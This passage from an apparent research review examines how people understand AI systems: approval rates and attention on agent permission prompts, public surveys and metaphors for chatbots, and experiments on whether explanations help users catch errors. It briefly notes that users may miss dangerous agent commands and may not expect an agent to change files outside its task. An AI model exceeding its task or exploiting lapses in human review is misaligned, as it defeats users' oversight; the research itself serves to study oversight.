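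Logs like these record users' reliance on an agent but not their beliefs about it, because people with very different mental models can approve the same command. A user may approve it after reading it, or because a backup exists, or because they mistakenly believe the agent cannot reach anything important.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review them. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a careful user might reject those 10 and 20 others that were harmless but unwanted. A careless user who rejected 30 at random would have the same 97% approval rate but would stop, on average, only 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

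To test whether users notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made that check the default in place of asking the user. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code. Still, the rejection rate was so low that many real users probably miss such commands too.

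The new default also changes what it means when users see no approval prompt. It used to mean that the agent had not tried to run a command or change a file that needed approval. Now the agent may have done so after the automated check classified the action as safe. Users who learned the product before August 2026 may still assume that the agent took no such action.

### Whether supervision asks too much of users

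Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current interfaces do not support the attention that supervising an agent requires. The user has to pursue a goal while judging whether each step is correct and anticipating its consequences. To judge one request, the user must remember the plan, what the agent has already done and what state it has left things in. The agent also produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and frequent prompts wear down the attention needed to answer them. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that operators who rarely do the work themselves will, over the longer term, lose the skill they need when they have to step in, a concern Lisanne Bainbridge raised about automation in 1983.

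The sheer number of actions an agent takes may make it impractical to check them all. In Anthropic's figures, a typical session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each. Spending 15 seconds on every action would take ten minutes, while the agent might need only three minutes to do the work, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described this problem, saying that constant clicking "defeats the point of being faster".

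The fall from 17% to 5% among the paid testers also looks like fading attention, but a change in belief could explain it too. After 50 harmless prompts, testers could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, especially in a test where mistakes had no consequences. The distinction matters because fewer prompts would help a tired user, but a user who has concluded that prompts are always safe needs some way to recognise the exception. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also lasted only one session, which is too short to show the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, since that would take months.

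Other evidence suggests that users pay attention when they can judge what they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but users clearly don't approve every plan automatically. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal and arrives before anything has happened, whereas judging a single command often requires technical knowledge and a memory of the previous 20 steps.

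This counts against the idea that people cannot supervise agents, and it supports Mitchell and colleagues' narrower claim that interfaces prompt users for attention in the wrong form. But plans can also omit important actions. A plan to "find and fix the login error" may be exactly what the programmer wants and still not mention that the agent will open .env.

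## Surveys of what the public believes about AI

Some participants in several of the interview studies believed that a chatbot looks up its answers, and this belief is also common among the wider public. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults which of four options describes what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. 45% said it is looking up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it is guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% that it is following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person is writing each answer in the background.

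### What a chatbot does and how it works

Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the full dataset that the Searchlight Institute published. The results are worse for questions about how a chatbot works than for questions about what it does.

| Question | Answer scored as correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions in text: 86% | Play video games, or control robots: 5% each |
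| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51% | The AI creates images in its mind: 21% |
| How does AI learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules for it: 33% |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words: 28% | Looking up the exact answer: 45% |

Most people therefore have at least a rough functional model, but far fewer can pick out a correct description of how a chatbot works internally.

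Using chatbots did not seem to help with the last question. Among regular users, 27% chose guessing the next words and 44% chose the database. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and closer to six for the roughly 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes, so regular users could be a little better or worse than everyone else, but they are clearly not much better. This fits Tullio and colleagues' finding that office workers' mental models kept much the same overall structure. Frequent users did better on how AI learns to write, as did college graduates, though they may also have read more about AI.

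The four answers to the last question add up to 100%, so people who did not know were not counted separately. If they picked at random, their answers would have been split evenly among the four options. Only 6% chose the human writer, so at most about 24% of respondents can have picked at random. Removing six points from every option would leave 39% for the database, 22% for guessing words and 15% for the script, with the database still well ahead.

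But people who don't know the answer may not pick at random. Someone who has never thought about the matter may choose "Looking up the exact answer in a database" because it sounds sensible, and researchers can't use a closed question to distinguish that person from someone who has believed it for years.

### Agreement without accuracy

The same figures show how far a shared mental model can be from an accurate one. The chance that two randomly chosen adults give the same answer is

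0.45² + 0.28² + 0.21² + 0.06² ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. In about 20 of those 33 percentage points, both people give the database answer. In only eight do both say that the AI is guessing the next words. So when two people agree about how a chatbot answers, they are wrong together about three times out of four, by the survey's scoring.

On the question about what chatbots do, by contrast, two people would agree in about 75 of 100 cases, and both would be right in 74 of those. A colleague's agreement is therefore much better evidence that you are right on this question than on the other. Two colleagues who both think that a chatbot retrieves its references from a database may each take the other's agreement as confirmation and not check the references.

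### Is the database answer wrong?

Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and people also encounter AI in search engines. In a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 65% at least sometimes saw AI summaries in their search results. Fathom reported in 2025 that Americans came across AI mainly through search engines and social media rather than separate AI apps. Someone who knows AI mainly through search summaries has good reason to think that it looks up its answers.

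The option is still wrong about the "exact answer", because even after a search, the language model writes the reply and can misread a page or add something the page does not contain. The option scored as correct is also incomplete, since "just predicts words" misleads people about products that can search or run programs. A respondent who knew that a chatbot first searches and then writes its reply would have to ignore half of what they knew to answer the question.

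A better survey would ask separately whether the chatbot searched for this particular answer and whether it copied the reply from a source or composed it. Both affect what the user should do. If the chatbot searched, the user can open the pages it found, and if it also composed the reply, the user should compare the reply with them.

Mishra suggests that believing chatbots use a database may lead people to trust them too much. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people who held the belief checked fewer answers. A student who opens every link is safer than one who opens none, even if only the second knows that chatbots predict words.

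### Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong

People can also expect mistakes without knowing what causes them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults with direct questions about errors.

| Statement, in shortened form | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
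| A definitive answer may still be wrong (true) | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| AI with internet access never makes things up (false) | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong (true) | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth (false) | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| AI makes things up only when people misuse it (false) | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Respondents were more aware that chatbots make mistakes than of when these occur. Only about half rejected the last two statements, in which the user is to blame for the chatbot's mistakes. Ethan also blamed the user in the interviews with blind users.

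These results are better than the 51% who could say what "hallucination" means, but that question partly tests vocabulary. In Eom and colleagues' survey, only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating. Many people evidently know about the errors but not the word. If 45% of adults think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and 74% know that a definitive answer may be wrong, at least 19% hold both beliefs, assuming that the two surveys describe the same public. The two beliefs are compatible, because databases contain mistakes, but people who hold both may expect an outdated or incorrect entry rather than an article that does not exist.

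Eom and colleagues' figures may be somewhat too high. Before answering the questions about generative AI, respondents read a description of it as a technology that creates new content by learning patterns from existing data, which is a hint that it does not simply retrieve things. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their views, though this tendency can't explain the result for AI with internet access, where the correct response was to disagree.

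In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and 33.3% disagreed. The statement is ambiguous. One person might agree because a chatbot waits for a prompt, while another might agree because they think AI never goes beyond its instructions. The second person would be unprepared for an AI agent that changes files outside its task.

People who use AI more are more confident that they understand it. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of respondents and 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average and daily users got 49%. Respondents would have averaged 50% by guessing if there were only two answers to choose from. Scores depend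 heavily on which statements are used, so the 48% does not conflict with the higher figures from Eom and colleagues. The comparison between daily users and everyone else is more informative, since both groups judged the same statements.

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers study, concluded that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. But the study surveyed each person only once, and people who feel confident about technology may instead be more likely to use AI every day.

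People can know that AI makes mistakes and still think it does better than a human. In a YouGov poll quoted in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026), 44% of Americans said AI was better than humans at questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. Opinions were closer on complex reasoning, where 33% said AI was better and 28% said it was worse. On creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. This comparison is closer to what a user needs than a general rating of accuracy, but the poll asked about humans in general. A lawyer may rightly think that AI answers legal questions better than most people and still be wrong to rely on it over her own knowledge.

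### What comes to mind as "AI"

Many surveys ask about "AI" without naming a product, and people do not all think of the same thing. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or language models, and 3% search engines.

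The small figure for search engines is consistent with the 45% who chose the database, because Pew asked for an example and Searchlight asked for an explanation. Someone can think of ChatGPT first and still believe that it works like a search engine.

The variety of answers affects how to read surveys of trust. A person who thinks of the Terminator and a person who thinks of a photo editor may both say they distrust AI, but for unrelated reasons. Average trust can also change because the word "AI" comes to bring different products to mind, even if nobody has changed their view of any one product. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, so what people mean by the word has probably shifted.

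### Twenty metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like …" in their own words, rather than choose from a list, and to give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected over 12,000 responses in 12 of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers told participants that the aim was to learn how they thought, not to test their accuracy.

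The researchers removed unusable answers and those that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, leaving 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group these by meaning into 50 clusters, which they then merged into 20. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Rarer ones included a genie (4%), a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%).

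Two randomly chosen participants whose metaphors fitted one of the 20 groups would be in the same group about 7% of the time, while two respondents to the Searchlight survey would agree 33% of the time. Much of that difference comes from the number of categories. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 5% of the time with 20. A short list of answers can therefore make the public's beliefs look more alike than they are.

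Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was a more likely subject than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers, search engines and mirrors became less common.

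Part of this rise could come from changes in who took part. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the share of white participants fell from 73.8% to 56.2%, and the share of men fell from 49.6% to 41.4%. Both groups used fewer human-like metaphors than other participants. But even if white and non-white participants' rates differed by ten percentage points, the change in ethnicity would raise the overall rate by less than two points, so changes in the sample are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

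The researchers also scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by how close its wording was to lists of words that suggest those qualities. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The scores run from −1 to 1, and percentages can exaggerate changes on such a scale, since a move from 0.05 to 0.07 is an increase of 40%. The fall in competence is also hard to interpret. AI models improved a great deal during these months, and "friend" may score lower than "computer" only because people don't usually describe friends in terms of competence.

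The human-like language people use for AI may also overstate their belief that it has a human-like mind. In interviews in the United States and India, CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that people lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and used words such as "thinking" and "reading" instead. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a librarian who can recite every book on the shelves. Although a librarian is a person, the comparison expresses a belief that AI looks things up.

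### Differences between groups

| Group | Compared with | Human-likeness | Warmth | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | Men | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Non-white participants | White participants | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Participants aged about 38 or over | Younger participants | Higher | No difference reported | Lower | Higher |

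Cheng and colleagues found that three groups used more human-like metaphors for AI than the comparison group, but two of them trusted AI more and one trusted it less. Thinking of AI as human-like therefore does not determine whether someone will trust it. The specific metaphors people chose may partly explain why. Women and non-binary people more often described AI as a robot or a genie, while men more often chose a teacher, a search engine or a computer. Non-white participants were more likely to choose a genie or a god, and white participants a search engine.

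Cheng and colleagues worry that groups who see AI as more human-like may be more likely to rely on it too much. The survey cannot confirm this because it did not measure how often people followed wrong answers or how good AI was at the tasks they used it for. Without those measurements, it also cannot show whether higher trust is better or worse calibrated.

The finding that "older" people trust AI more is mostly about people in their forties and fifties, because the participants were 37.6 years old on average and only 2.7% of the first month's sample were 65 or over. In the Searchlight data, older people were more likely to think that programmers had written rules for AI, while Generation Z did best on how it learns. Eom and colleagues found that adults under 26 were the most likely to call AI highly risky for society (57%, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over). The youngest adults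 seem to know more about AI and worry about it more, although these surveys do not show that the same young people do both.

Education was related to knowledge in the Searchlight survey, but made almost no difference to how risky people thought AI was. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 48% of people with a high school education or less called AI highly risky for society, as did 48% of college graduates. Explaining how AI works may therefore do little to change how dangerous people think it is.

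Some differences in trust probably have nothing to do with how people think AI works. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers-led project that they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Changes in politics are a more likely cause than changes in knowledge of language models, which would be unlikely to move the two parties in opposite directions.

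These surveys all cover only the United States, which Cheng and colleagues call a key limitation of their own work. CNTI's interviews suggest that people in India have similar trouble describing what a chatbot does, but they don't measure how many think it looks up answers in a database. To measure that, researchers would need to put the Searchlight question to large samples in several countries, after checking that the translated answer options mean the same thing in each language.

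### How much of trust the metaphors explain

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people's metaphors for AI predicted their trust in it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much a person used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%, for a total of 21%.

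These figures are modest. Compared with guessing that everyone has average trust, knowing the first set of facts would reduce the typical error by about 6%, and knowing the metaphors and scores as well would bring the total reduction to about 11%. The metaphors help predict trust, but two people who both compare AI to a brain can still trust it to very different degrees.

Apart from how much people used AI, its perceived warmth and competence predicted trust best, and its perceived human-likeness mattered less. People who compared AI to a thief tended to have low trust in it, even though a thief is a person, while those who compared it to a brain or a god tended to have high trust. As in the interviews, the kind of person AI was compared to seemed to matter more than whether it was compared to a person.

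Part of the relationship may come from how the survey measured trust. Its questions covered whether AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. Someone who calls AI "a wise old friend" is already expressing a good opinion of it, so they would probably also predict a positive effect. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering these questions, which may have influenced their answers.

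The direction of cause is also unclear. A metaphor might lead someone to trust AI, or someone who has had good results might choose a friendly metaphor. Heavy use could produce both the trust and the metaphor. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to give people different descriptions of the same system and see whether their trust changes, as some have done.

### The public and the people who build AI

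Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the public's beliefs with those of staff at Anthropic, an AI company, by asking both groups mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary of the research, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026.

Staff and US adults had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for its future. Ninety-one percent of staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed adults expected 28%.

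Agreement about the present is mildly reassuring, since the staff have more opportunity to test the models. But the agreement is about what AI can do in general, not where it makes mistakes. Also, not everyone at an AI company designs models, and Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in believing that AI will succeed.

The disagreement about the future may come partly from experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to turn each person's answers into a forecast of US growth in 2030. The median forecast was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. The two groups seemed to have similar views of how the economy works. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also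 expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong.

A programmer at Anthropic who expects AI to do 75% of her work and a nurse who expects it to do 28% of his could both be right, because their jobs differ. On the Nobel question, however, both groups are predicting the same event, so one must be further from the truth. A survey taken in 2026 cannot show which, and the staff's greater knowledge of today's models does not guarantee a better forecast.

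## Experiments on learning how a system works and where it fails

Surveys can show who knows more about AI, but not whether that knowledge changes how people use it, because people who know more also differ in other ways. Experiments address this problem by randomly choosing whom to teach. Early experiments of this kind found that people operate a machine better when they know how it works inside, but a recent one with an AI writing assistant found that people who knew more made more errors.

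### A control panel and a diagram

Kieras and Bovair taught 40 people to operate a control panel with a switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned them by rote. The others first studied a diagram of the panel's internal parts and had to pass a quiz on it. The diagram presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship Enterprise. Power flows through a booster to two accumulators, and either one can fire the weapon.

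| Measure | Studied the diagram | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The diagram took people 1,141 seconds to learn on average and saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so they spent about six minutes more on training in total. At that rate, they would have made up the time spent learning the diagram after about 15 procedures.

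Studying the diagram also made one kind of mistake more common. People who had studied it sometimes decided that the panel could not work, presumably because of what they inferred from the lights, and gave up without pressing the firing button. They did this about 49 times over the three tests, compared with about 15 times for people who had learned by rote, although the diagram group made far fewer errors overall.

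In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first pass through the malfunctions, the five who had the diagram averaged nine actions per problem, and the five without it averaged 23. The panel behaved identically for everyone, but it seemed arbitrary to people who had no model of it. Some of them suspected a trick, and one said, "You guys are changing the rules."

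*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) then tested which part of the explanation was useful. Thirty people had to work out how to operate the panel. Some knew which control was connected to which component, and some had read the starship story. One group read only the story's invented physics, including how antimatter powers the weapon, and nothing about the controls.

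| Average number of actions tried | With the story | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| Knew what each control was connected to | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Did not know | 17.7 | 24.3 |

Knowing the connections made a large difference. The effect of the story was not statistically significant, though the two groups without the connections had only five people each. Kieras and Bovair had already suggested that knowing how a system works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and that the knowledge can be quite superficial. A telephone user, for example, does not need to understand the switching network. Similarly, an accurate account of how neural networks learn may not help someone use a chatbot.

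### A music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, ran a similar experiment on software that learns from its user. Sixty-two people spent five days using an internet radio service that chose songs for them and accepted feedback such as "too mellow". All had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the service, and 30 had another 15 minutes on how it chose the songs, including how it determined that two artists were similar.

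The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions about how to get the service to play certain music. Each answer counted as plus or minus one, multiplied by the number of options the participant felt able to rule out. People who had the longer tutorial scored higher both at the start and five days later. Using the service did not significantly change either group's score, but it made people with the shorter tutorial more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the longer-tutorial group's 5.3. In the Rutgers survey, daily users of AI were also more confident than other people but did not know much more.

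There is less evidence that understanding helped people get better music. Those with the longer tutorial were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and people's final scores did not predict their satisfaction. People whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the service had been worth the effort, but the improvement in scores explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Success may also have led to the improvement, since people who get good results from their adjustments have more reason to keep experimenting.

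Kulesza and colleagues argue against this because people who made more adjustments improved more only if they had received the longer tutorial (the correlation was 0.39 in that group and 0.01 in the other). But with about 30 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

The longer tutorial may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose in 22 of the 30 people who took it and in 16 of the 32 who did not, though this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). The study does show that ordinary users can learn how such a system works in 15 minutes and remember it for at least five days.

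### A writing assistant with planted errors

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people catch an AI's mistakes. They had 48 people write a cover letter for a customer service job at an invented company, using an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old language model. When a writer pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Writers could also type instructions, such as "use positive language", in a separate box. The researchers had the software insert a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

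Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that gave the same instructions and also explained how the assistant worked: a language model produces a list of likely continuations, the software filters them, and the text and instructions already entered affect the output. Rismani and colleagues expected viewers of the longer video to steer the assistant more deliberately and write letters with fewer errors.

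Participants who saw the longer video understood the assistant better. For example, 79% of them knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21% of those who saw the shorter video. But their letters contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one letter at random from each group, the better-informed writer's letter would have the higher error rate about 68% of the time.

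| Measure | Shorter video | Longer video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers correct, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.253 |
| Share of the letter the participant typed | 61% | 58% | 0.305 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |

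Both groups avoided the planted mistakes fairly well, given that someone choosing suggestions at random would have had flawed ones 40% of the time. The groups also behaved alike in most other ways. They requested about the same number of suggestions, edited them about equally and gave about the same number of instructions. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant differences between the groups.

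### How firm is the result?

With only 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is hard to justify when the result goes against the prediction, but a two-sided test still gives a p-value of about 0.025. They also tested 11 hypotheses. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 24%.

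A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite. Of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the shorter video, 22% were flawed, compared with 11% for the longer video. The pilot was too small to outweigh the main study of 48 people, but the reversal is a reason for caution. After seeing the surprising result in the letters, Rismani and colleagues then analysed which flawed suggestions people had accepted, and they did not correct the p-values from that analysis for the number of tests.

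Another possible cause is language. Two-thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the longer one. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. For a 25-point difference in native speakers to produce a gap of 0.67 standard deviations, non-native speakers would have to write letters about 2.7 standard deviations worse (0.67 / 0.25), which is implausible for people who used English every day at work or university. If their letters were one standard deviation worse, language would account for a little over a third of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They did not report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters.

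The result also applies to a narrow group. The researchers chose people who knew little about AI writing assistants, and only 72 of the 295 applicants qualified. Most participants were in their twenties. Experienced users have often seen an assistant make mistakes, so a video might affect them less.

### Was it overtrust?

Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this interpretation, but that difference is not statistically significant after they correct for multiple tests.

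Other results fit less well. People who trusted the assistant too much should have accepted more of its suggestions, but the two groups accepted about the same proportion. Neither group thought the suggestions were free of errors. On a five-point scale, people who saw the longer video rated that statement 2.13 on average, and the others rated it 1.71. In interviews, most participants said they had noticed the mistakes. The problem was therefore that some people let individual mistakes through, even though they knew the assistant made mistakes.

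One possible reason is that people who had just learned how their own words shape the suggestions concentrated on getting the right content and read less closely for spelling. Rismani and colleagues also mention this possibility, and they noticed that a few people who saw the longer video wrote more detailed instructions. They add that writers may reasonably have preferred speed to polish, but that applies to both groups and would explain the gap only if the video changed people's priorities.

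Tiredness is a simpler explanation. The longer video took five more minutes and may have made people concentrate less. Five of the 24 people who watched it got the easiest quiz question wrong by agreeing that the assistant "does not rely on AI", while everyone who saw the shorter video got it right. The researchers think those five misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If so, some people may also have read the suggestions less carefully. A control video of the same length on an unrelated subject would have tested this.

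The content of the lesson may matter more than any of these. Rismani and colleagues' list of topics in the longer video does not include mistakes. The software separately prompted the language model to insert the mistakes, so they did not come from the process the video described. Someone who correctly understood that a language model produces likely continuations would expect its grammar to be good. The video therefore described most of the system accurately but did not help people predict the errors they had to catch.

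### Learning where an AI fails

People can also learn an error boundary without any explanation of how the system works. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which an AI called Marvin judges whether each box in a series is defective. The player can accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. The true answers are random, so players can't learn to judge the boxes themselves. They can only learn when Marvin is wrong, because its mistakes follow a rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

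Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. Over 100 boxes, a player who accepts every answer breaks even, because the 80 correct answers earn $3.20 and the 20 wrong ones cost $3.20. A player who knows the rule and computes the blue squares makes $3.20.

The team's longer paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), tested what makes such a rule easy to learn. Players did better when the rule had few conditions and when Marvin broke down every time the conditions applied, not just sometimes. The researchers also varied the number of features that define each box. More features make the search harder because there are more rules to consider. If each feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules of the "blue and square" type for boxes with three features and 60 for boxes with six.

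Players also saw the result of every decision immediately, which is rare in ordinary work with AI. A student who pastes a reference invented by an AI into an essay may learn of the mistake weeks later or never.

First impressions can also mislead users. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people anchor on what they see early when they use an AI that explains itself, which affects both their mental models and how much they rely on it. This could happen in the game. If a fifth of the boxes are blue squares and they come up at random, about 11% of players will see none in the first ten boxes (0.8^10). Those players will see Marvin get everything right and have no reason to look for a rule.

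Language models' errors seldom follow such a simple rule, which is one reason people had trouble predicting them in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux. Those experiments used models that are now old. Bansal and colleagues' results are less dated because the researchers chose Marvin's errors themselves.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also examines patterns of AI errors and says that little earlier research had compared them.

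### When an update moves the boundary

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when an AI improves. Players judged 150 boxes, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version made mistakes only where the old one had. For others, it also made mistakes on boxes the old version had got right. Players did better after the update if it introduced no new mistakes. Players whose update did introduce new mistakes did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved at all, because they had to learn the boundary again.

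The payments show why this can happen. In the extreme case in the last column below, the update corrects all of Marvin's old mistakes but introduces 15 new ones per 100 boxes.

| Earnings per 100 boxes | Before the update | After, no new mistakes | After, only new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Computes where the old version failed | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
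| Computes where the new version fails | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

In the extreme case, a player who still follows the old rule loses nearly all of their earnings even though Marvin has become more accurate. They compute 20 boxes themselves that Marvin would now get right, and accept 15 wrong answers on boxes where they have learned to trust it. The loss is so large because a mistake costs four times what a correct answer earns.

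Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

An update with no new mistakes scores 1. The extreme case scores 65/80 (about 0.81), so an update can do a lot of damage and still score fairly high. The researchers then simulated updates to programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital by training each program on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The second version was always better at telling the cases apart, but the compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76.

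Developers can train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty when the new version gets a case wrong that the old one got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the programs noticeably less accurate. The simulations involved no users, so they show that such updates are possible but not how much people benefit from them.

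### What could reconcile the results

Knowing how a system works helped people with the control panel, had unclear benefits with the radio service and may have done harm with the writing assistant. The experiments differed in what people could work out from the explanations and in how they found out during the task that something had gone wrong.

| Experiment | What people could work out from the explanation | How they found out about an error |
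|---|---|---|
| Control panel | Which control to use next | The light did not flash |
| Radio service | What feedback to give | They heard a song they disliked |
| Writing assistant | How their words affected the suggestions | They had to proofread |

People using the control panel could tell from the diagram and lights together which component had failed and what to try instead. The explanation of the writing assistant did not help people decide which suggestions to check, but it could have. The researchers had instructed the language model to put each mistake within the first eight words of a suggestion. If the video had explained this, people would have learned both how the system works and where it fails, and they could have read those eight words more carefully.

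Structural knowledge should therefore improve oversight when users can work out from it where the system fails. Rismani and colleagues cite a driving study in which people who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than people who knew only how to operate it. Understanding that logic helps a driver judge when to step in. Knowing how a language model is trained can sometimes help users predict errors too, as when Adam, one of the blind users, attributed ChatGPT's mistakes in Maori to a lack of Maori text. But users can rarely work out from such knowledge which sentence in a particular answer is wrong.

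How visible the errors are determines how much the user has to do to catch them. A radio listener notices a bad song without looking for it. A spelling mistake is just as plain to anyone who reads the sentence closely, but nothing interrupts a writer who doesn't. An explanation that makes a system feel familiar would do little harm on the radio, where listeners notice the errors anyway, and more harm in a task where people must decide to look for them.

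This account fits the results, but no one designed the experiments to test it, and they differ in many other ways. The writing result may also shrink or disappear in a larger study. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests a way to separate the two kinds of knowledge. It proposes telling users how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. These "behavior descriptions" need not include how the AI works.

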